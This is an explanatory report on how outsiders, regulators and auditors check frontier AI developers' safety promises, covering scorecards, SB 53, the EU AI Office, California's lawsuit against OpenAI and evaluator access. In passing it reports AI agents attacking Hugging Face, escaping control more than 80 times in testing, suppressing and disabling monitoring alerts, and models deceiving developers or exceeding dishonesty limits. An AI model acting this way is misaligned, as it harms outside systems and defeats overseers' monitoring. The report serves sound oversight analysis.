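A company can get a low grade because it does little or because it publishes little about what it does. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they couldn't find enough public evidence, yet only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. They defend this rule by pointing out that the companies made the commitments publicly and have spoken in favour of transparency. They also think it is fairer to rely on what companies publish, because each company then controls its own score. They accept that too much detail about protecting model weights could help thieves. But for each question on that subject, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably do the same.

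Companies can also get credit for criteria that don't apply to them. The average score for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92%, partly because half the companies made no models that generate either and passed automatically.

SaferAI's scores depend entirely on the wording of the frameworks. xAI scored 21% for risk analysis, the same as Anthropic, although six days after publishing its framework it released a coding model that exceeded its own limit on dishonesty. Stelling and colleagues concede that a careful company with a thin document could score below a careless one with a better document, but respond that their criteria cover practices companies ought to make public. Detailed promises may expose a company to legal liability, but Stelling and colleagues consider that part of a framework's purpose. They also concede that they checked whether a commitment exists, not whether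 it is any good, so a company could score well for defining a capability threshold that is far too high.

The Future of Life Institute comes closer to grading conduct, because it considers incidents and news reports. Although Meta had a reasonable whistleblowing policy, the institute's experts marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They could do so only because the agreement had become public. The institute admits that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

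### When a grade goes out of date

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy that SaferAI had graded, so the 34% grade applies to a withdrawn document. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so OpenAI's score of 2.28 does not reflect its models' attack on Hugging Face in July. The White House study is even older.

Graders can score the companies again, but doing so takes more of their time. When the institute published its index, Stein-Perlman had not updated AI Lab Watch, his scorecard of developers, since September 2025. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so readers should look for the newest scores before quoting the paper.

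Repeated grades help track a company only if the method stays the same. The institute kept 35 indicators from its previous edition, added two on safety incidents and military use, and brought in one new expert. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C could partly reflect those changes.

Stelling and colleagues keep their method fixed for this reason, and it helped them spot promises that had weakened. Google DeepMind once defined a dangerous speed-up in AI research with an example, twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The next version referred only to "historical rates", and SaferAI lowered the company's score. The graders accept that a company may have good reasons for such a change, but say outsiders can't judge those reasons unless the company publishes them.

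A group without time for a full round of grading could regrade a single company when that company changes its framework. Regrading it on all 65 of SaferAI's criteria would take about 43 hours at the rates assumed above. The group could reduce this by first comparing the old and new frameworks to see which scores don't need to change.

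## What regulators can do with the evidence

Regulators can demand answers from a company that is free to ignore a low grade or a reporter's email. In some places they can also run their own tests on the model or take the company to court. But officials often start from the same published documents as everyone else, and getting from those documents to a penalty takes four steps.

Regulators first need a lead, such as a passage in a system card, an incident report, a tip from an employee or a watchdog's complaint. The lead has to point to a legal duty, so a complaint that quotes the company's promise, the condition that triggers it and the company's reply saves an official hours of reading. The official then demands the company's own records. This takes legal authority and enough technical knowledge to name the right records, because a company can answer a vague request with blog posts.

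If the records don't settle the question, someone has to interview staff, examine systems or test the model. The regulator must then show that a specific act broke a specific rule, and its lawyers must be able to defend that finding in court.

| Step | California | European Union | New York, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive reports | Office of Emergency Services | AI Office | DIGIT |
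| Demand records | Attorney General, by subpoena | AI Office, by binding request | Attorney General, by subpoena |
| Inspect or test | SB 53 gives no such power | AI Office, or experts it appoints | A state research centre can test released models |
| Penalise | Up to $1 million per violation, through the courts | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, through the courts |

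### What reaches California's emergency office

The Office of Emergency Services, which also handles wildfires and earthquakes, receives companies' incident reports and their summaries of risk from using their models internally. According to the text of SB 53 on the legal site Counsel Stack, an incident report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. An official who reads it learns that something went wrong but may not learn why, or whether the company was following its safety framework.

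Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Only the Attorney General can sue a company for failing to comply, and National Law Review notes that private citizens cannot. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* adds that penalties depend on how serious the violation was, up to $1 million per violation.

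Many incidents don't have to be reported to California's Office of Emergency Services, because a loss of control counts as "critical" only if it causes death or injury. No one reported either after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. Parts of the attack might still have qualified, because National Law Review's summary of the definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) calls the reporting threshold a high bar. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom told the office and another agency to recommend ways to cover more loss-of-control incidents.

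The deadline is also weak because a company's 15 days start only when it discovers the incident. According to the state, OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control of its agents when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

State officials began asking OpenAI questions within weeks. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded information about the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Pennsylvania has no law like SB 53, but an attorney general doesn't need one to ask a company for an explanation.

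California then demanded answers by subpoena. Its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September, and *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced the subpoena at the end of the month. The notice also says the state is monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, 47 days after serving the subpoena.

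The subpoena produced at least one fact that no outsider could have found in a system card. According to the state's filing, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. OpenAI may have counted differently for the two purposes, but a watchdog using only public documents would have had no reason to ask about the discrepancy.

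In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knows of. He says the company sent little besides public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. Johnson (2026) reported these accusations in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* and asked OpenAI for comment. No court has ruled on the accusations.

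The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's defence. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July, and said the company would keep working constructively with Bonta's office.

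Those reports can also help the state. Bonta cited OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Only a prosecutor could compare that public passage with the company's answers to a subpoena. But when the state can quote a developer's disclosures against it, the developer has a reason to publish less. A legal duty to disclose reduces this problem because a company that withheld such information would be breaking the law.

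The first page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. Bonta later alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to what SB 53 prohibits. The older laws have some advantages. Unfair competition law covers misleading statements to the public, and a nuisance claim lets a judge order a company to change how it works. Neither law requires the state to show that a catastrophe was likely.

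The fines are much smaller, however. The state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the fines would total $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court could count far more violations, such as one for every customer misled. Even so, the orders Bonta wants would probably matter more to OpenAI than the fines. They would require the company to stop the alleged practices and give up any profits from them.

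Outsiders can learn from the Hugging Face case to base a complaint on a confirmed incident. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex in February depended on an ambiguous phrase and a disputed test of autonomy. In the Hugging Face case, a victim had reported an attack and OpenAI had admitted that its models carried it out. The state still needed a subpoena, but it didn't have to prove first that the attack had happened.

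### Brussels can ask for the model itself

The EU's AI Office has broader powers under the AI Act, and has had them since 2 August 2026. It sent its first binding requests for information that month. A request must state its purpose and a deadline, and warn of the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A request does not mean that the Office suspects the company of breaking the rules.

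If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, the Office can evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. It may appoint outside experts to do the testing and may require access to the model, including its source code. SB 53 gives California officials no equivalent power, so an official who doubts a test result would have to seek access to the model through the courts or persuade the company to cooperate.

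The Commission can then require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine also rises with the company's annual turnover. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, 3% would be €300 million, while California's maximum for one violation would still be $1 million.

The Act gives companies that build products on a general-purpose model a formal right to complain about it. Anyone else, including journalists and campaigners, can write to the AI Office or alert the scientific panel, but cannot require either to respond. A campaign group that finds a developer has broken a promise might look for such a company willing to file the complaint.

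### New York before its law takes effect

DIGIT, New York's new office, cannot yet enforce the RAISE Act against developers. The office could not bring a case under the Act over a breach in December 2026, although the Attorney General could still use the state's older consumer-protection laws.

DIGIT is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Its staff are used to handling confidential reports from large companies, but that experience won't help them judge whether a biology test was well designed. The Binghamton research centre can help them do so for released models. For an unreleased model, DIGIT will depend on the developer's account unless the Attorney General obtains more information.

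New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents should give it information sooner than California. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that on 18 November a panel advising Newsom proposed a 48-hour deadline for California. The panel also wants state officials to be able to shut down a dangerous model if its developer refuses to act. Neither proposal is law yet, and California's legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December.

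An emergency shutdown would be a harder test of a regulator's skills than a lawsuit. Bonta's lawyers had months to study the July attack, which lasted about two and a half days. An official deciding whether to shut down a model during an attack would have to judge within hours whether the developer had contained it, and would have to rely mostly on what the developer told her.

### The argument for trusting companies first

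California's approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which based its principles on "trust but verify". In their November 2026 guide for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend the idea as a way to resolve what they call an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that a government may regulate too early and lock in bad rules, or wait too long and leave people unprotected. They think SB 53 can ease the dilemma because the evidence companies disclose can inform later rules.

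Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, made a similar case for flexibility a year earlier. Critics of SB 1047, a broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, had objected to its requirement that developers build in a way to shut down their models. SB 53 instead sets general requirements, and companies fill in the details as better practices emerge.

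Critics reply that the state trusts companies to verify their own compliance. A California State Assembly analysis acknowledged that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures; companies only had to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law "merely provides disclosure of intentions", whereas managing these risks requires verified compliance and institutions able to check it. SB 1047 would have required audits and created a dedicated regulatory board, although the Stanford analysis accepts that these were politically impossible at the time.

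Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan put the objection more simply in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*: "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework". She was explaining one of two laws, signed in September, that set standards for outside auditors.

The critics are right that SB 53 lets the emergency office receive evidence but gives it little power to check it. In the OpenAI case, the Attorney General did the checking, using a general power to issue subpoenas, and only after an attack. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues partly agree with the critics. They write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and want California to build up its capacity for testing and get enough information about serious incidents.

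Their claim that disclosure leads to better rules is harder to assess after one year. Newsom may have learned from evidence, since he now supports a shutdown requirement like the one he vetoed, but Jefferson Public Radio attributes the change to public alarm after a series of attacks by AI agents and a warning from a researcher who had left Anthropic. The public learned of the July attack from announcements by the companies involved, which is evidence for the value of disclosure in general, but not for the documents SB 53 requires.

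### How much detail to demand

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that early choices, including how detailed safety frameworks are, will shape how California manages risk for years. Officials have reasons to want more detail. For example, a prosecutor would have to argue over what OpenAI meant by "large-scale internal deployment" before getting to the evidence.

If regulators demand detail in a company's framework, the company may respond by promising less, because it can be penalised for breaking any promise the framework contains. In Gallagher's judgement, Anthropic wrote a separate and much thinner framework for SB 53. Detailed rules can also become outdated when a test becomes too easy for new models.

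A regulator could limit its requirements to the points that decide a case: which finding triggers a duty, what the company must then do, and by when. The company could still choose its own tests and update them. This would make compliance much easier to check, but it wouldn't strengthen a weak threshold.

### Sorting incident reports

According to the guide, California must also decide early how it will choose which incident reports to investigate first. Before that, the state must decide what companies should report. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that lower-risk incidents and early warning signs should usually be reported voluntarily. It fears that a broad legal duty would discourage companies from sharing them.

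The difference between OpenAI's two counts is a reason to doubt that voluntary disclosure is enough. If the state is right, the company left at least 53 incidents out of its public total. Some may have been trivial, but officials can't judge that without seeing the incidents, and a series of small escapes might have warned them of the attack in July.

Broader reporting would create more work, though perhaps less than companies suggest. If five developers each reported 80 incidents a year and an analyst spent two hours on each report, the reviews would take 800 hours, or about half of one person's working year. If one report in ten then needed two weeks of investigation, that would add 3,200 hours. Two or three people could do all of this if they understood how AI agents work and could get the companies' logs, but an office without such people would struggle with even ten reports.

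The definitions could take longer to settle than the staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the phrase "critical safety incident" with a similar one in a 2022 federal law on cyberattacks. Four years later, officials still hadn't settled what companies had to report under that law. California could avoid some of this delay by publishing examples of incidents that do and don't qualify.

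### Governments that can test models

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test AI models, but neither is a regulator, and both rely on developers to give them access to models before release. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that by May 2026 CAISI had voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Hatheway does not regard CAISI as independent of the industry, partly because it describes itself as the industry's main point of contact in government.

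Developers give these bodies access voluntarily, so what the bodies may tell a regulator about unpublished findings probably depends on their agreements with the developers. The British institute has arranged joint testing with its American counterpart. California can send incident reports to the federal government, but a state law can't require a federal agency to send test results back. An attorney general could try to subpoena the developer's copy of the findings instead. Officials can also read the outside test results that developers publish in their system cards.

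Even a well-staffed body needs time to test a model. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute and written before 2025, describes three levels of testing. Light, automated tests take one to two weeks, including quality checks and a report. If those raise concerns, standard tests with some manual work take another one to two weeks. The most thorough tests, which can include trials with human participants, take several more weeks.

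Developers released or announced at least seven models in September 2026. If one team tests one model at a time, light testing of all seven would take 7 to 14 weeks of team time, so a government would need roughly two to four teams to keep up at that pace. If every model needed all three levels of testing, and the last level took four weeks, each model would take six to eight weeks and the government would need about 10 to 13 teams. The old estimates may be too low, because newer models act on their own for longer.

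The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out this problem in a proposal for mandatory CAISI testing before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could legally release one untested if CAISI missed a deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep pace with every release.

More staff would not remove every limit. The British institute considered the science too immature for its tests to certify that a model is safe. A regulator could use a bad result to challenge a developer's claim, but could not take a good result as proof of safety, because the testers might have missed some dangers.

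### Counting the people who can do the work

An office's total headcount can overstate its technical strength. In 2025 the European Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 people, including lawyers, economists and administrative assistants as well as technology specialists. Budgets have also varied widely. The British government committed £100 million to the institute's forerunner in 2023, while Congress provided up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024. Both figures are too old to show what either body can do now.

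SB 53 gave the Office of Emergency Services new duties without setting a minimum number of technical staff. Reporters could ask that office, and its counterparts in New York and Brussels, how many employees can run or check a model evaluation, how many of those posts are vacant, what the yearly budget for that work is, and what salary the best-paid technical post offers. California's public-records exemption for companies' reports does not cover the office's own staffing.

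Answers about staffing would help readers judge every other power in this process. A regulator with two vacancies on a team of four may take the developer's word for claims it has the legal right to check. A reporter could tell whether the regulator is able to fill those vacancies by comparing the salary and required experience in its job advertisements with those for a similar post at a developer.

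Hatheway writes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, drawn by pay that universities can't match. Most of the people able to evaluate the most capable models work for the companies building them, and nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is privately owned. A government that raised its salaries would still have to give researchers enough computing power to do the work.

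### Moving between regulators and developers

The Carnegie guide shows how small this field is. Five of its 13 writers changed jobs during or after the work. Michael Chen moved from Oxford to California's Office of Emergency Services, which has to put much of the guide's subject into practice. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar moved from Carnegie to Anthropic, which SB 53 regulates. Two others joined Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and one moved to another research institute. Dean Ball, one of the guide's five advisers, went to OpenAI.

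The guide discloses all these moves and says that Chen and Cuéllar finished their work on it before changing employers. Nothing in the disclosure suggests that anyone shaped the advice to suit a future employer. Chen's move may be what California needs, since few people have spent months studying how to implement the law. A regulator that refused to hire anyone with ties to this community would have few qualified applicants.

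The same people also work on several parts of the system. Sophie Williams, another of the guide's writers, co-wrote the 2025 paper on compliance reviews. Rob Reich, one of the four experts on Newsom's panel, previously advised the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Their experience improves the advice, but when a report, a government panel and a regulator agree, an outsider should check whether the same few people shaped all three conclusions before treating them as independent.

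Officials' moves to developers carry a more direct risk. An official who hopes to work for OpenAI next year might hesitate to sign a subpoena against it, and one who has just left the regulator may know which questions it can't answer. California has addressed part of this problem for private auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that an audit firm may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months.

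A similar rule for regulators would do more harm in an office with only a handful of technical staff, because excluding one person could leave nobody able to read the evidence. The office could instead let a developer's former employees explain how its systems work while someone else decides whether to open a case. It could also publish where its technical staff worked before and where they go next, so outsiders could see how often the regulator and the companies hire the same people.

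## Relying on a specialist's review

A reporter who can't judge a virology test can quote a specialist who has, and many officials are in the same position. They don't have to do the technical work themselves, but they still have to decide how much to trust the specialist's verdict.

Outsiders who rely on a specialist's review need to know four things about it. The first is who paid, because an evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to please it. The second is what the evaluator saw, because someone who tested only the finished model can't say whether the company followed its own rules. The third is how long the work took, because finding no problem in three days is much weaker evidence than finding none in three months. The fourth is who controlled publication, because a developer that could edit the report may have removed dangers the evaluator found.

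### What evaluators disclose about their own work

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that evaluators publish these facts in a standard form, called an audit card, either separately or as part of a system card. Evaluators would also use the card to justify their methods, state their assumptions and limits, and say what would make the findings out of date, such as further training of the model.

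They scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on each part of the card to see how much evaluators already disclosed. For each part, a report got 2 points for full information, 1 for a minimum and 0 for none.

| What the report should disclose | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Who checked the work, and how readers can respond | 1.10 |
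| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| What access, time and computing power they had | 0.35 |
| How they were chosen and paid, and any conflicts of interest | 0.15 |

The reports were weakest on the facts that a lay reader most needs. Only three of the 20, all from AI developers, gave any information about selection, payment or conflicts of interest, and they mostly described contracts with the people who provided human scores for comparison. The seven reports by outside evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, scored zero on this part. No report said when its findings would expire.

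These scores only measure disclosure, so an evaluator could get full marks for a poor test by describing it honestly. Some evaluators have also become more open since then. METR states on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to their models. When METR (2026) reviewed one section of Anthropic's February risk report, it published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on how they differed. METR also tried to mark each conclusion that depended on evidence the public can't see, so readers can tell which ones they have to take on trust.

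Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten experts, who said that other evaluators use these reports more than policymakers do. Policymakers have little time and tend to read only for the main points, so an evaluator who wants them to use a report properly should put the facts about payment, access and publication on the first page.

### How a compliance review works

Most outside reviews test models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations of models that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about the models' abilities and safeguards. Checking whether a company kept its promises requires a compliance review, and Homewood and colleagues set out the choices involved.

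The company first needs to find a reviewer, but no type of firm has all the necessary skills. The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) have long experience of compliance work and keeping secrets, but know little about the most advanced AI. The AI evaluators METR and Apollo Research know the technology well, but had never done a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues wrote in 2025. Homewood and colleagues suggest combining the two types of firm. For instance, an accounting firm could subcontract work to an evaluator.

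The reviewer needs evidence such as board minutes, internal reports, staff interviews and system logs. Companies have some reason to be careful about sharing it. An Amazon Web Services insider found a flaw during a compliance review and later used it to reach sensitive banking data at Capital One. Staff may also hold back in interviews because they fear retaliation or because a delayed launch would cost them money. Anonymous surveys and private interviews can help.

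Next, the reviewer has to turn each promise into something she can check. She can grade the promises as written, which takes little work but doesn't clarify vague wording. Alternatively, the company can translate each promise into "controls", specific steps that a reviewer can mark as done or not done.

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute involved OpenAI's promise of safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment". A reviewer grading that wording would have had to guess what "large-scale" meant. With controls, OpenAI would have had to define the term in advance. For example, it might have set the threshold at more than 100 employees and required a named manager to approve the safeguards before the 101st employee got access. The reviewer could then have compared the approval date with the access logs.

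The company, or a firm it hires, writes the controls before the review, so the company could choose ones it already meets. An outsider who reads that a company passed should ask to see the controls.

Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three packages, though a company can mix them:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an AI evaluator | Big Four firm and several specialists |
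| Evidence | High-level documents, such as organisation charts and board minutes | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily operations and technical systems |
| Method | Promises as written | A short list of controls | A detailed list of controls |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company fails | It delays nothing | It delays some work until it fixes a few key areas | It delays some work until it fixes more key areas |
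| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Outsiders would gain very little from the minimalist package. A company could announce that a famous accounting firm had reviewed its compliance, without saying whether it had passed. It could also schedule the review for a time when it expected to do well. Homewood and colleagues offer this package as a realistic first step, but a reporter could conclude from such an announcement only that a review had happened.

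The middle package would help officials more than the public. The company would publish the overall result but give the summary report only to selected groups, such as large customers and government bodies. A regulator with the summary may then know why the company passed, but a campaigner would not.

### What each level of audit can show

Readers also need a way to tell a light review from a deep one. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. Their audits would test a company's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They also give rough cost estimates, which they describe as very uncertain.

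| Level | Time | What auditors see | A conclusion they could support | What they could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, used remotely, and a little internal information | In three weeks of testing, they found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that are hard to bring out; staff ignoring the written rules; anything hidden | $300,000 to $600,000 |
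| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the model's inner workings, safety documents, decision records, interviews | They repeated the company's tests, and the company followed its release procedure | Problems in areas they didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years | All models, and major decisions as the company makes them | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
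| AAL-4 | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | The company kept to its limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level any outside assessment had reached. Brundage and colleagues want AAL-1 to be the minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 to be the near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-2 would be possible by mid-2026, and AAL-3 perhaps in early 2027 if serious investment began soon.

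Many of the earlier questions that outsiders could not answer require an AAL-2 audit. For example, an auditor would need decision records to find out whether OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had properly examined a model's results. An AAL-2 auditor would also see information on past incidents, and so might have noticed the ones that California says OpenAI left out of its public count. If a company deliberately hid incidents from its auditors, finding them would probably take an AAL-3 audit.

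Even a correct finding can mislead someone who applies it too widely. An auditor might show that a company controls its main product well but never see a riskier model that only employees use. The company might also change a safety filter the week after the test. Brundage and colleagues call these mistakes "abstraction errors" and want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds. A reader can guard against these errors by quoting the auditor's conclusion with the model version and the dates.

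### Days to test a model

Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is an appropriate time for most outside evaluations. But evaluators often get much less, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 had about a week.

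The situation doesn't seem to have improved. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reports that some testers said they had far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several testers may also have to share one connection to the model, and because the company caps the number of queries, they can run out before the testing period ends.

With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find obvious weaknesses using tests they already have, but they rarely have time to design new tests or repeat ones that failed. A longer period also has drawbacks. The company has to supervise the evaluators and may have to delay its launch. The company may also keep changing the model in the meantime, so that the evaluators examine a version customers never receive.

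Good tests are also becoming expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test that would require models to find serious, unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million, which could exceed the estimated price of an AAL-1 audit. One AI company told him that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead.

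The Code requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't explain what that means for a particular model. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose three access levels:

- **AL1:** Evaluators can question the model, read its answers and see basic information about it. This might be enough for a minor update.
- **AL2:** They also see some of the model's inner workings, can train it further on their own data, and learn how the company ran its own tests. This would suit a model that is much more capable than the last one.
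- **AL3:** They have full access to the model's inner workings and detailed information about its training and safeguards. This would suit an exceptional leap in ability, or a release that depends on the test results.

Deeper access helps because further training can bring out abilities that a model doesn't show in response to ordinary questions. Deeper access also gives evaluators more knowledge that a competitor or attacker could use, although a company can reduce that risk by keeping the model on its own servers. The three access levels are the researchers' interpretation of the Code. They are easy to confuse with the assurance levels, but those cover the whole company, so a week of AL3 access to one model would fall far short of an AAL-3 audit.

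Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says the deadlines are short and access is limited because companies give access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. Companies can also refuse access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September.

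Testing just before release may also be too late. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims would do harm during training or internal tests. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, when one of them had not yet been released. Examining a company's work during training and internal testing requires evaluators who are already inside the company.

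### Who decides what evaluators publish

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in "embedded" evaluators, outside specialists who work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge the same day, and OpenAI later said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

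Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, however, cites two people familiar with the private negotiations, who said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. By 8 October, one of the sources said, Anthropic's position towards some evaluators appeared to have changed.

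Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with control their methods, conclusions and what they publish. For new firms, however, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It removes confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major cuts.

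These replies leave much of the original report unrefuted. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, and a company can treat the evidence a reader needs most as confidential. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

Anthropic's agreement with METR gives the evaluators more freedom than that. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees began work at the company in October, with access to most internal tools. They can't see customer data or legal advice, and they can see the design of Anthropic's models only if the company approves an exception. METR can publish its views on risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic can't veto them and can demand cuts only in narrow categories agreed in advance. If METR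 thinks the cuts are excessive, it can say so publicly.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the terms. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can use what OpenAI employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, so readers should check for those notes before reading the conclusions.

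The other three agreements are narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run, although it had proposed a broad survey. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that only employees use. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall well short of Altman's pledge, because the four outside evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal chat and can speak only to certain staff. He also points out that none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments.

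Employees may also be reluctant to talk to the evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, and two of them believe it was because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed their account and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Mikita Balesni, one of the three, wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, Apollo will learn less from its interviews than the agreement allows.

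Financial ties between a developer and its reviewer are a separate problem. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody should do this work while having other significant business with the developer. Anthropic's own criteria also call for evaluators who don't depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but a harsh report could put a valuable partnership at risk.

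### The argument over an audit market

Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, wants to build a market for this kind of checking. Under his proposal, the government would set safety standards and license private organisations to verify that developers meet them. Developers that chose to take part would get some protection from lawsuits. Freedman believes this would keep technical findings separate from politics.

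Scholl argues in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that such a market would reward the most lenient auditor. His main example is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency refused to give the top rating, the bank could go to another. The agencies were government-certified too, but any punishment for bad ratings was years away, while a strict agency would have lost business immediately.

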